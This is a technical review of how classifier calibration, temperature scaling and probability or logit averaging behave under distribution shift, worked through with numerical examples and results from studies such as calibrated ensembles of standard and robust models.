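# Calibration and ensembling under distribution shift: what theory exists and what a formal account would need

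## The question and the terms it needs

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers also give each class a probability, which people use to decide how far to trust an answer. People can rely on these probabilities when they are calibrated, which means roughly that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A classifier that is calibrated on in-distribution (ID) data, drawn from the same distribution as its training data, is often not calibrated on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, such as satellite images from another continent. The change from one distribution to the other is a distribution shift.

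An ensemble is a predictor that combines several models, in the simplest case by averaging their probabilities. Averaging often works even when those probabilities are poor, although a model with inflated confidence can override a better one. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) paired a standard model, trained in the ordinary way, with a robust model, trained or built to avoid spurious features (features that predict the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere). One of their datasets, Entity-30, has thirty broad categories such as food and motor vehicles, and its OOD images show sub-categories absent from the training set. Both models had calibration errors of about one percentage point on ID images, but on OOD images the errors were 15.4 points for the standard model and 14.3 for the robust one.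 The standard model classified 60.7% of the OOD images correctly, the robust model 63.2%, and their average 64.7%. The average's 1.5-point lead over the robust model is small, given an uncertainty of about a point in the robust model's accuracy, but the pattern recurs on most of their datasets.

Two models can both be badly calibrated on new data while their average still beats either. This seems to depend on their relative calibration, meaning how their calibration errors compare. If both models are overconfident to a similar degree, the answer given with more confidence may still be the better one. The open question is when relative calibration tracks accuracy on shifted data.

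### Confidence, calibration and expected calibration error

A classifier with K classes first computes K raw scores, the logits z₁ to z_K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

probability of class k = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability, here 66.5%.

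The usual definition of calibration comes from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). A model is perfectly calibrated on a distribution if, for every value p, the answers it gives with confidence p are right with probability p. This definition concerns only the top class. The proofs of Kumar and colleagues need a stricter condition, which is that among inputs with the same predicted probabilities for all classes, every class occurs as often as its probability indicates. A model can meet the weaker condition while its probabilities for the other classes are wrong, and these errors matter only when its probabilities are combined with another model's.

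No finite dataset has enough predictions at exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort predictions into bins and compare mean confidence with accuracy in each bin. The table does this for two invented models with the same confidences but different accuracies.

| Confidence | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy, model 1 | Accuracy, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 200 | 55% | 50% | 70% |
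| 70–80% | 300 | 75% | 65% | 75% |
| 90–100% | 500 | 95% | 81% | 89% |
| All | 1,000 | 81% | 70% | 81% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each. For model 1 it is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 14 = 11 points. For model 2 it is 0.2 × 15 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 6 = 6 points.

The overconfidence gap, a cruder measure than ECE, is a model's average confidence minus its accuracy. Model 1 has a gap of 11 points, the same as its ECE, because it is overconfident in every bin. Model 2 has a gap of zero because its underconfidence in the lower bins cancels its overconfidence in the upper ones. ECE is never smaller than the size of the gap, and the two are equal when all the calibration errors are in the same direction. The two Entity-30 models had mean confidences of 76.1% and 77.5% on the OOD images,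 which gives gaps of 15.4 and 14.3 points. These equal their ECEs, so both models were overconfident in more or less every bin.

A known fault of ECE, which matters for any comparison between models, is that it can give a forecaster who reports the true probabilities a higher error than one who repeats the same forecast every time. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider a set of yes-or-no events whose true probabilities lie anywhere between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who reports each true probability never reports the same number twice. Without bins, each forecast is compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1, so the measured error is at least one third. A forecaster who says 50% every time gets an error close to zero. Binning reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For ECE, its binned variants and several smoother measures, Hartline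 and colleagues prove that replacing all of a model's forecasts with their average never raises the measured error.

### Calibration without accuracy

Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, point out that even with unlimited data, a constant forecaster that always outputs the average label is perfectly calibrated, as is the best possible predictor. *On Individual Risk* (2014) gives the example of a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain each morning is calibrated overall but has shown no ability to forecast the weather. In classification, a model that assigns probability 1/K to each of K equally common classes is also calibrated, but it is right only as often as a random guess.

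A calibrated forecaster may still fail to separate cases with different outcomes. The Brier score, the mean squared distance between forecast and outcome, captures both properties, and *Calibeating* (2022) splits it into a calibration score and a refinement score. The refinement score measures how much outcomes still vary among cases with the same forecast. In the alternating rain example, the constant forecaster has a calibration score of zero and a Brier score of 1/4, while someone who calls every day correctly scores zero on both. A low ECE by itself is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, and a rule that always picks the better-calibrated of two models could pick the constant one.

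### Temperature scaling

Neural networks are often overconfident, and the standard fix is temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's logits by one number, the temperature T, chosen on held-out data. With T = 2, the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence falls from 66.5% to 50.6%. The classes stay in the same order, so the model's accuracy does not change. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling cut the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in a hundred classes, from 16.5% to 1.3%.

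Temperature scaling divides a model's logits by a temperature T, but multiplying is often more convenient. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) write the method as multiplication of the logits by β = 1/T, and they trace it to a test that the statistician David Cox proposed in 1958. A model's scale factor on a distribution is the number by which its logits must be multiplied for the model to be calibrated on that distribution. A factor of one means the model needs no correction, and a factor below one means its probabilities are too extreme. Mattei and Loureiro also prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of the logits that preserves every answer. More flexible linear corrections, which mix the logits of different classes, can change what the model predicts.

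There are two common ways to choose the temperature. One minimises the log loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class. The other, which Kumar and colleagues used, adjusts the temperature until mean confidence equals accuracy. The second method closes the overconfidence gap but does not guarantee calibration within individual bins. It would leave Model 2 in the table unchanged, with T = 1 and an ECE of 6 points. A scale factor that produces full calibration therefore need not exist, and arguments that use one assume that rescaling can correct all of a model's calibration errors.

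A scale factor is also specific to the distribution it was fitted on. *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble* (2023) argues that test sets harder than the calibration set need a different correction. In one case in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite imagery, a temperature fitted on clear images did not improve calibration on cloudy ones, where the ECE was 0.403 with the correction and 0.400 without it.

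### Kinds of shift

Any claim about how a model will perform on new data needs an assumption that limits how the data may change. Suppose the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped while the pictures stay the same. No method could detect the swap from the pictures alone, and a previously perfect classifier would get every label wrong. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* uses this example to motivate three restricted kinds of shift.

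Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. The textbook's example is a classifier of cats and dogs that is trained on photographs and then applied to cartoons. Under label shift, the frequency of the labels changes while the distribution of inputs given each label stays the same, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms do not change. Under concept shift, the probability of a label given the input changes, as when the same soft drink goes by a different name in another part of the United States.

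Covariate shift can break calibration, although it seems the mildest kind of shift because it leaves the relation between input and label unchanged. Suppose a model has 80% confidence on a group of inputs. Half are easy, and the model is always right on them. The other half are hard, and it is right on 60% of them. Its accuracy on the whole group is 80%, which matches its confidence. Now suppose the new distribution contains three hard inputs for every easy one, with the same relation between input and label. Accuracy in the group falls to 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 60% = 70%, while confidence stays at 80%. The density ratio, which measures how many times as likely an input is under the new distribution as under the old, is 1.5 for the hard inputs here and 0.5 for the easy ones. For an input that the old distribution never produced, the ratio is infinite. Entity-30 comes close to this case because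 it contains unseen sub-categories.

### Two ways to combine models

An ensemble of two models can average their probabilities or add their logits. Adding logits is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities class by class and rescaling the products to sum to one. With only two classes, both methods predict the same class. If the models give class 1 the probabilities a and b, the average favours class 1 when a + b > 1, and the product favours it when ab > (1 − a)(1 − b), which simplifies to the same condition. When the two models disagree, both methods choose the more confident model's answer.

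Kumar and colleagues tried both methods after temperature-scaling each model on ID data, and on their two-class tasks of recognising cropland and classifying faces the OOD accuracies came out identical. With more classes the methods can part ways:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Model B | 1% | 45% | 54% |
| Average of probabilities | 45.5% | 27% | 27.5% |
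| Sum of logits | 16% | 74% | 10% |

The average picks the same class as model A, the more confident of the two. The sum of logits picks class 2, which neither model ranked first, because model B's 1% probability for class 1 nearly rules it out. This difference matters when comparing theory with experiment, because Kumar and colleagues prove their theorems for added logits but average probabilities in their main experiments, having found that slightly more reliable on OOD data. The benchmark *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) recommends temperature-scaling each member before combining them, though it focuses more on the ensemble's calibration than on its accuracy.

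### Three versions of relative calibration

"Relative calibration" has no settled definition in the literature. In *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So*, Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025) use relative comparison to mean finding which of several models has the smallest calibration error. *V-ECE* (2026) similarly tests estimators by whether they rank eight models correctly, and observes that an overestimate common to all the models does not change the ranking. However, *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) warns that comparing two models by their raw estimates is not necessarily meaningful. A ranking by calibration error also does not answer the question about ensembles, since the constant forecaster would rank first. Kumar and colleagues come closer to that question when they describe models as "miscalibrated by the same amount", but that phrase can mean several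 things, and three readings are worth distinguishing.

**The average version** holds that the model with the higher mean confidence on the new data is also the more accurate one. Whether it does is a matter of arithmetic. A model's accuracy equals its mean confidence minus its overconfidence gap, so for any models A and B on the same data:

accuracy of A − accuracy of B = (mean confidence of A − mean confidence of B) − (gap of A − gap of B)

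Suppose models A and B have mean confidences of 85% and 80%, and each model's confidence exceeds its accuracy by a gap of 10 points. Their accuracies are then 75% and 70%. The gaps cancel, so the difference in confidence equals the difference in accuracy even though both models are poorly calibrated. If A's gap is instead 20 points and B's is 5, their accuracies are 65% and 75%, and the more confident model is less accurate by 10 points. In general, ranking by confidence is correct as long as the more confident model's gap exceeds the other's by less than its lead in confidence. This follows from the identity that accuracy equals mean confidence minus the gap, which holds for every model and every kind of shift and so predicts nothing by itself. A theory would have to explain why the gaps should be close.

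Sometimes they are not, as in Landcover, a task of recognising six types of land from satellite measurements, with ID data from outside Africa and OOD data from Africa. On the OOD data, the standard model of Kumar and colleagues had a mean confidence of 72.0% and an accuracy of 55.7%, a gap of 16.3 points. The robust model had a mean confidence of 66.0% and an accuracy of 60.4%, a gap of 5.6 points. The standard model was therefore 6.0 points more confident but 4.7 points less accurate, because its gap was 10.7 points larger. Yet the ensemble, which averages the two models, reached 60.8% accuracy, level with the robust model or slightly above it. The ensemble succeeded even though the average version failed, so that version cannot be the whole explanation.

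Under **the scale version**, both models need the same scale factor on the new data. Multiplying both models' logits by a common factor multiplies their sum by that factor, which doesn't change the top class. An ensemble that adds logits therefore gives the same answers whether or not the models are corrected, so we don't need to know the factor. This argument fails when the ensemble averages probabilities and there are more than two classes. In the table above, dividing all the logits by four changes the top class of the average from class 1 to class 2.

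Equal scale factors do not imply equal gaps, or even the average version. Take two models on a two-class task, each with a scale factor of one half. Halving a logit means taking the square root of the odds. Model A has 76.9% confidence on every input, which is odds of 3.3 to 1. The true odds that it is right are the square root of that, 1.8 to 1, so its accuracy is 64.6%. Model B has 50% confidence on half the inputs, where it is right 50% of the time, and 99.97% confidence on the rest, where it is right 98.2% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 74.1%, more than nine points higher than A's, although its mean confidence is lower, at 75.0%. The average version can also hold without the scale version, as it does for one model with 90% confidence and 85% accuracy and another with 80% confidence and 60% accuracy.

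**The case-by-case version** holds that when the models disagree, the more confident one is usually right. This version is the closest to what an ensemble does, because on a two-class task the average follows the more confident model when the two disagree and repeats their shared answer when they agree. Suppose they disagree on 200 inputs out of 1,000, with A right on 80 of these and B on 120. If the more confident model is right on 140, the ensemble gets 20 more inputs right than B and 60 more than A. If it is right on only 110, it is still usually right, but the ensemble does worse than B. The ensemble beats both models only if the more confident model is right on more of the disagreements than either A or B. Mean confidence can mislead here because most of it comes from inputs on which the models agree, where a model may be very overconfident without changing any of the ensemble's answers.

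One might hope that calibration secures the case-by-case version. It does not, even when both models are perfectly calibrated and so share a scale factor of one. In this invented two-class example, the two kinds of input are equally common:

| Inputs | A's confidence | A right | B's confidence | B right | Average right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of the first kind | 90% | 90 | 80% | 100 | 90 |
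| 100 of the second kind | 70% | 70 | 80% | 60 | 60 |
| All 200 | 80% | 160 | 80% | 160 | 150 |

Both models are calibrated: each of A's confidences matches its accuracy, and B, which always has 80% confidence, is right 80% of the time. The average follows A on the first kind of input and B on the second. In both cases the other model is more accurate, so the average's accuracy is five points below that of either model. B's accuracy differs greatly between the two kinds of input, but only A's confidence distinguishes them. Calibrating each model separately does not rule this out, so a guarantee for the average needs a condition on the two models jointly. Kumar and colleagues assume that the models' outputs are independent given the true class.

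## Combining calibrated forecasts when nothing shifts

Statisticians worked on combining probability forecasts decades before neural networks, mostly for weather forecasts and expert opinion. They usually consider a yes-or-no event, such as rain tomorrow, and a forecaster who gives its probability each day. A two-class model is such a forecaster, giving the probability of class 1 instead of rain. The distribution stays fixed, so a forecaster who is calibrated on past days is also calibrated on future ones. Even in this setting, the easiest one to study, calibration does less for an ensemble than one might expect.

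### Splitting the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation that compares the forecaster with two others. The recalibrated forecaster replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on the days that received it. The constant forecaster always gives the overall frequency of rain. The three parts are then:

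- reliability = Brier score of the original − Brier score of the recalibrated forecaster
- resolution = Brier score of the constant − Brier score of the recalibrated forecaster
- uncertainty = Brier score of the constant forecaster

The original Brier score equals reliability − resolution + uncertainty, because the other terms cancel. Reliability is the calibration score from the previous section. It is the mean squared distance between the forecasts and the observed frequencies that follow them, so it is zero for a calibrated forecaster. Despite its name, a high value is bad. Resolution is the mean squared distance between those frequencies and the overall frequency, and a high value is good.

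Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on 50 days, of which 35 are wet, and a 20% chance on another 50, of which 15 are wet. The observed frequencies are 70% and 30%, each 10 points from the forecast, so reliability is 0.1² = 0.01. Each is 20 points from the overall frequency of 50%, so resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. Uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the Brier score is 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.22. Recalibration would lower the Brier score to 0.21, the refinement score of the previous section, but would leave the forecaster's accuracy at 70%.

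The split also works for scores that don't use squared distance. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if any other report does worse. The Brier score and the log loss are both strictly proper. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) derives the same three parts for every strictly proper score and any finite number of outcomes, so the split also applies to classifiers with many classes.

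### Ordering calibrated forecasters

Calibrated forecasters all have a reliability term of zero, so only resolution separates a good one from a useless one. *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) compares such forecasters by refinement. Forecaster A is at least as refined as forecaster B if someone who sees only A's forecasts could add random noise to them and produce forecasts with the same statistical properties as B's. Suppose it rains on half of all days and A always correctly says 0% or 100%. Randomly changing three quarters of A's 100% forecasts to 75% and the rest to 25%, and three quarters of A's 0% forecasts to 25% and the rest to 75%, produces a calibrated forecaster who says only 25% or 75%. A is at least as refined as this forecaster but not vice versa, because adding noise to the 25% and 75% forecasts cannot reproduce A's.

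The perfect forecaster is more refined than any other, and the constant forecaster is the least refined. DeGroot and Fienberg show that a more refined forecaster gets a better expected score under every strictly proper rule. They use an older theorem that A is at least as refined as B exactly when A's average of c(forecast) is at least as high as B's for every continuous convex function c. One such function is the forecaster's confidence, which is the larger of x and 1 − x for a forecast x. A more refined forecaster therefore has at least as high a mean confidence. Its accuracy is also at least as high, because a calibrated forecaster's accuracy equals its mean confidence.

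Many pairs have no such order. In this invented example it rains on half of all days and both forecasters are calibrated:

| | Forecasts | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 20% on half the days, 80% on the other half | 80% | 0.16 |
| Forecaster B | 0% on a fifth of days, 50% on three fifths, 100% on a fifth | 70% | 0.15 |

A is more accurate, but B has the better Brier score because B is certain and right on two fifths of the days. Neither is more refined than the other. So even with perfect calibration and no shift, which model is better can depend on the score, and a theory about accuracy has to address accuracy specifically.

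Refinement also ranks forecasters one at a time, and a forecaster who is worse alone may still add something to a better one. DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, gives an extreme case with two experts who only ever say 25% or 75%:

| Expert A | Expert B | Share of cases | The event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 1/16 | always occurs |
| 25% | 75% | 3/16 | never occurs |
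| 75% | 25% | 3/16 | never occurs |
| 75% | 75% | 9/16 | always occurs |

Each expert is calibrated. For example, A says 25% in 4/16 of cases, and the event occurs in a quarter of those, or 1/16 of all cases. Each expert is right 75% of the time, yet anyone who knows the table can predict the event perfectly from the two forecasts together. Averaging the forecasts loses this information. The average is 25% in the top row, where the event is certain, and 50% whenever the experts disagree. If a coin toss settles the ties, the average is right 75% of the time, no better than one expert. The value of having both forecasts depends on how they vary together, which can't be determined from either expert's record alone.

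### Why log-odds add

Suppose that rain and no rain are equally likely, that both forecasters are calibrated, and that their forecasts are independent given the outcome. Independence here means that among wet days, knowing A's forecast doesn't help you predict B's, and likewise among dry days. With these assumptions, there is a simple rule for combining the forecasts.

When A says a, calibration means that the odds of rain are a/(1 − a). By Bayes' rule, these odds equal the odds before the forecast multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often A says a on wet days as on dry ones. The odds before the forecast are 1, so the likelihood ratio is itself a/(1 − a). For B's forecast b it is b/(1 − b). Independence given the outcome means that the likelihood ratio for the pair is the product of the two, and therefore:

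odds of rain given both forecasts = a/(1 − a) × b/(1 − b)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log-odds add. With two classes, a model's log-odds are the difference between its two logits, so the rule amounts to adding the models' logits.

If both forecasters say 80%, each forecast gives odds of 4 to 1. The combined odds are 16 to 1, a probability of 16/17, or about 94%. Counting days gives the same result. If each forecaster says 80% on 80 of 100 wet days and 20 of 100 dry days, and 20% on the rest, then both say 80% on 64 wet days (80% of 80) and 4 dry days (20% of 20). It rains on 64 of those 68 days, which is 16/17. The average of the two forecasts, 80%, is too low because it leaves out the new evidence B supplied and is the same as if B had only repeated A's forecast.

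If B copies A, the right answer is 80%, and adding log-odds counts the same evidence twice. If the classes are unequal, the combined odds must be divided by the odds before any forecast. For example, if it rains on 80% of days and both forecasters always say 80%, their forecasts add no information, and the formula gives 16 ÷ 4 = 4 to 1, or 80% again. DeGroot's example of two experts shows that independence must hold given the outcome. Their forecasts are independent over all cases (each says 25% a quarter of the time, and both do so in 1/16 of cases), but once the outcome is known, one forecast determines the other.

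Statisticians call a weighted average of probabilities a linear pool. A logarithmic pool is a weighted sum of log-probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Its weights traditionally sum to one, in which case two forecasts of 80% give 80%. The derivation above instead gives each forecast a weight of one. With two equally weighted forecasts on a two-class task, all these pools choose the same class and differ only in confidence. Under the assumptions of the derivation, the plain average is therefore wrong only in its probability, and it still chooses the best class that the two forecasts allow. Kumar and colleagues use this fact for their standard and robust models.

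### Averages of calibrated forecasts are not calibrated

Ranjan and Gneiting prove in *Combining probability forecasts* (2010) that any weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts, with positive weight on at least two of them, is uncalibrated and lacks sharpness. Sharpness is how close forecasts are to 0% or 100%. The theorem does not require the forecasts to be independent. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) traces related results to Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995) and to Hora (2004), who proved the same for forecasts of continuous quantities.

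The proof rests on a short identity, which Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, also use to study neural networks. Write Y for the outcome, 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, and p for the forecast. If a forecaster is calibrated, then on days with forecast p the expected squared error is p(1 − p), the variance of an event with probability p. Define D as the actual mean squared error minus this expected one:

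D = average of [(Y − p)² − p(1 − p)]

D is zero for every calibrated forecaster. Expanding the squares for an equal-weight average of forecasts p₁ and p₂ gives:

D of the average = ½ (D of p₁ + D of p₂) − ½ × average of (p₁ − p₂)²

If both forecasters are calibrated, the first term is zero. The second is negative unless the two always agree, so if they ever disagree, D is negative for the average and the average cannot be calibrated. A negative D means that the squared errors are smaller than the forecasts imply, typically because the forecasts are too close to 50%. DeGroot and Fienberg had noted the clearest case, the average of a perfect forecaster and a constant one. If it rains on half of all days, this average gives a 75% chance of rain on every wet day and 25% on every dry day, which is always on the correct side of 50% but badly underconfident.

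The more the forecasters differ, the larger the loss of calibration. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) notes that a diverse set of forecasters can therefore improve the central estimate while making the pooled probabilities underconfident. Other kinds of averaging do not necessarily help. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives an example with a model of three forecasters of a continuous quantity. The expected squared error of the central forecast was 2.83, but the pooled distribution had an expected variance of 4.17 when the probabilities were averaged and 3.5 when the quantiles were averaged (the values that the quantity should stay below with a given probability), so both distributions were too wide. Ranjan and Gneiting correct the linear pool by recalibrating its output with a curve fitted to past data.

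### Ensembles of neural networks

Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, link the loss of calibration to accuracy for any number of classes. The only calibration they require is that mean confidence equals accuracy, which means an overconfidence gap of zero. On any input, the ensemble's confidence is the average of the probabilities that its members give to the ensemble's answer, and no member gives that answer a higher probability than it gives its own top class. The ensemble's mean confidence is therefore at most the average of the members' mean confidences, which equals their average accuracy if they have no gap. If the ensemble also has no gap, its accuracy cannot exceed that average.

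An ensemble that improves on the average accuracy of its calibrated members must be underconfident. If ten members each have 80% accuracy and 80% mean confidence, and the ensemble reaches 83% accuracy, its mean confidence is at least three points below its accuracy. When averaging lowers accuracy, the ensemble can be overconfident instead. In the previous section's example, two calibrated models with 80% accuracy had an average with 75%. If those models disagree as rarely as their accuracies allow, the average's mean confidence is 77.5%, which makes it overconfident by 2.5 points. Its D is still negative, as the theorem requires, so a negative D does not always mean that mean confidence is below accuracy.

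Wu and Gales tested ensembles of four network designs on CIFAR-100. After they calibrated the members by temperature scaling, the ensembles were underconfident. They also compared fitting temperatures before averaging with fitting one temperature afterwards:

| Network design | Accuracy | ECE, no scaling | ECE, scaled before averaging | ECE, scaled after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 49.2% | 11.6% | 3.2% | 2.2% |
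| DenseNet-100 | 81.3% | 2.5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 82.7% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Wide ResNet-28 | 83.5% | 3.2% | 1.9% | 1.8% |

Scaling after averaging was clearly better only for LeNet, a small, old design. More relevant here, scaling the members before averaging never changed an ensemble's accuracy by more than 0.04 points, and accuracy also stayed steady when Wu and Gales varied a single shared temperature over a wide range. This fits the scale version of relative calibration, since networks of one design, trained in the same way, probably need similar scale factors. The results are weaker evidence about pairs as different as a standard and a robust model. When Wu and Gales combined all four designs, they fitted unequal weights, and LeNet's was 2%.

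Rahaman and Thiery studied ensembles of 30 networks trained on very few images, such as 1,000 from CIFAR-10. Averaging consistently lowered confidence, which improved calibration when the individual networks were overconfident, as networks usually are, but harmed it when they were already calibrated or underconfident. Mixup, a training method that blends pairs of images and their labels, tends to produce underconfident networks. With mixup on the full CIFAR-100 training set, models created by randomly dropping out parts of a network had an average ECE of 4.9% individually and 9.1% as an ensemble. Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging, then fitting a single temperature, which could halve the ECE of a standard ensemble in their experiments with little data.

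Ensembles thus have a reputation for good calibration partly because averaging lowers confidence and most networks happen to be overconfident. The reduction need not cancel the overconfidence exactly.

### Pooling the answers of language models

Log-odds pooling has reappeared in systems where several language models work on the same question. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, had two models answer a question, read each other's reasoning and answer again. They tested 30 combinations of model pair and dataset, across five datasets. They took confidence either from the probability of the generated text or from the model's stated certainty, and first calibrated it for each model on held-out data. In their main method, a model keeps its original answer unless the exchange has raised its confidence by more than a learned threshold.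 The system then adds the two models' log-odds if they agree, so two confidences of 80% become 94%. If they disagree, it follows the more confident model and subtracts the smaller log-odds from the larger.

The results were overconfident, as expected when models have read each other's arguments. Elahi and colleagues therefore multiplied the combined log-odds by a discount fitted on held-out data. A discount of 1 corresponds to independent evidence, while a discount of 0.5 would leave two confidences of 80% at 80% when combined. The fitted discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings. Its median was 0.65, which combines two confidences of 80% into 86%. For the main method, the discount reduced the ECE from 10.0% to 5.5% with text probabilities and from 11.2% to 6.3% with stated certainty.

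The discount doesn't measure only shared evidence, because it also absorbs any calibration error left over from the first step. But it shows how far a real system can be from the independence that the additive rule assumes. Like temperature scaling, the discount left every answer unchanged. The pooled answers were about as good as those of the better single model. On weighted F1, a measure similar to accuracy, the average change ranged from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 3.4, depending on the dataset and the source of confidence. Dependence between the models mostly damaged the confidence in the answers, much as in the ensembles of Wu and Gales.

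### Comparing calibrated models

When two models are calibrated on a fixed distribution, we can tell which is more accurate without labels. Both have an overconfidence gap of zero, so the average version of relative calibration holds for the pair. We can also compare their expected scores without labels, because a calibrated forecaster's expected score depends only on how often each forecast occurs. An ensemble's accuracy, however, depends on how its members' errors coincide, even when each member is perfectly calibrated.

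Both pooling rules rely on calibrated forecasts, and a shift removes that guarantee. The additive rule uses a/(1 − a) as the likelihood ratio of a calibrated forecast a, but this ratio may be wrong on new data. Suppose two forecasters both say 80%, but those forecasts are now right only 70% of the time. If the forecasts are still independent given the outcome and the classes are still equally common, the combined probability should be 84% instead of 94%, but this shared error doesn't change the predicted class. An error in only one forecaster can change it. Suppose A gives 80% to rain and B gives 70% to no rain, so both pools choose rain. If B is still calibrated but A's 80% forecasts are now right only 60% of the time, the evidence favours no rain, because the odds of 7 to 3 for no rain outweigh the odds of 3 to 2 for rain.

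## Averaging a standard and a robust model after calibrating on familiar data

Pooling works best with calibrated models, but calibrating a model for a new distribution normally requires labels from that distribution, which are often unavailable. Kumar and colleagues instead calibrated a standard and a robust model on ID data, averaged the two, and tested whether the benefit carried over to OOD data. They wanted to avoid a common trade-off, in which methods that make a model more accurate on OOD data make it less accurate on ID data. Their goal was an ensemble at least as accurate as the standard model on ID data and as the robust model on OOD data.

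### The procedure

Each model gets its own temperature, fitted on 500 held-out in-distribution examples so that mean confidence equals accuracy. Raising the temperature lowers mean confidence, so a binary search finds the right value. The ensemble averages the two models' probabilities with equal weight and predicts the class with the highest average. The temperatures stay the same on out-of-distribution data.

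Scaling the models before averaging them can change which class the ensemble predicts, as *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) points out. Suppose that on a two-class task the standard model gives 95% to class 1 and the robust model gives 80% to class 2. The average favours class 1. If calibration gives the standard model a temperature of 2.7, its 95% becomes 75%, and the average favours class 2.

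After this step, the average ECE on ID test data was 1.6 points for the standard models and 2.3 for the robust ones. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, the robust model still had an ID ECE of 8.1 points, even though its mean confidence (87.0%) was close to its accuracy (86.3%).

### Datasets and models

Kumar and colleagues took their models from earlier studies. They used twelve training sets and fourteen OOD test sets, three for ImageNet and one for each of the others. Eleven of the shifts are natural, meaning the new data differ in geography, sub-category or style. In the other three, benchmark designers reversed a spurious feature.

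| Dataset | ID data | OOD data | Robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landcover | Land outside Africa | Land in Africa | In-N-Out |
| Cropland | Iowa, Missouri, Illinois | Indiana, Kentucky | In-N-Out |
| iWildCam | Wildlife photos from over 200 cameras | Cameras in other places | CORAL |
| Living-17 | Some species, e.g. black bears | Other species, e.g. polar bears | Linear probe |
| Entity-30 | Some sub-categories | Other sub-categories | Linear probe |
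| DomainNet | Sketches | Photographs | Linear probe |
| CIFAR-10 | Small images in ten classes | STL-10, a separate collection | Linear probe |
| CelebA | Faces without hats | Faces with hats | In-N-Out |
| ImageNet | Photographs in 1,000 classes | New photographs (V2), art and cartoons (R), sketches | Zero-shot CLIP |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds mostly on water, landbirds on land | Backgrounds swapped | Group DRO |
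| MNLI | Negation words go with contradiction | Link reversed | Group DRO |
| CivilComments | Mentions of Christian identity go with non-toxic comments | Link reversed | Group DRO |

The robust models come from five methods:

- **Linear probe.** The standard model is a pretrained network with all its parameters retrained on ID data, which is called full fine-tuning. The robust model keeps the pretrained network fixed and trains only a new last layer. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, trained these models. They found that full fine-tuning changes a network's internal features more for ID inputs than for OOD inputs, so a last layer fitted to the changed features suits OOD inputs less well.
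- **In-N-Out.** The standard model receives extra information with each input, such as climate data for Landcover. The robust model doesn't receive it, and instead first learns to predict it from the main input.
- **Zero-shot CLIP.** CLIP is a network trained on images and their captions. It can classify an image by finding the best match among phrases like "photo of an apple", without training on ImageNet. The standard model is fine-tuned on ImageNet.
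- **CORAL.** Training penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of the network's features.
- **Group DRO.** Training gives more weight to examples that break the spurious pattern, such as waterbirds on land.

In-N-Out's first step uses unlabelled OOD inputs as well as ID ones, so the claim that the method needs no OOD data applies to calibrating and averaging, but not to training the robust models for Landcover, Cropland and CelebA.

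The expected trade-off doesn't always appear. On DomainNet and CelebA, the robust model is also more accurate on ID data. The standard model is better on ImageNet-V2, an OOD dataset that closely imitates ImageNet.

### Accuracy on natural and reversed shifts

On the nine ID test sets with natural shifts, the ensemble averaged 90.3% accuracy, against 88.7% for the standard models and 86.8% for the robust ones. It matched or beat the better model on eight of the nine. The table gives OOD accuracies, including those of an ensemble that averages the models without calibration. For the last three datasets, accuracy is measured on the group of examples where the model does worst.

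| OOD test set | Standard | Robust | Uncalibrated ensemble | Calibrated ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-30 | 60.7% | 63.2% | 64.6% | 64.7% |
| DomainNet | about 55% | about 87% | 78.7% | 86.1% |
| STL-10 | 82.4% | 85.1% | 87.2% | 87.3% |
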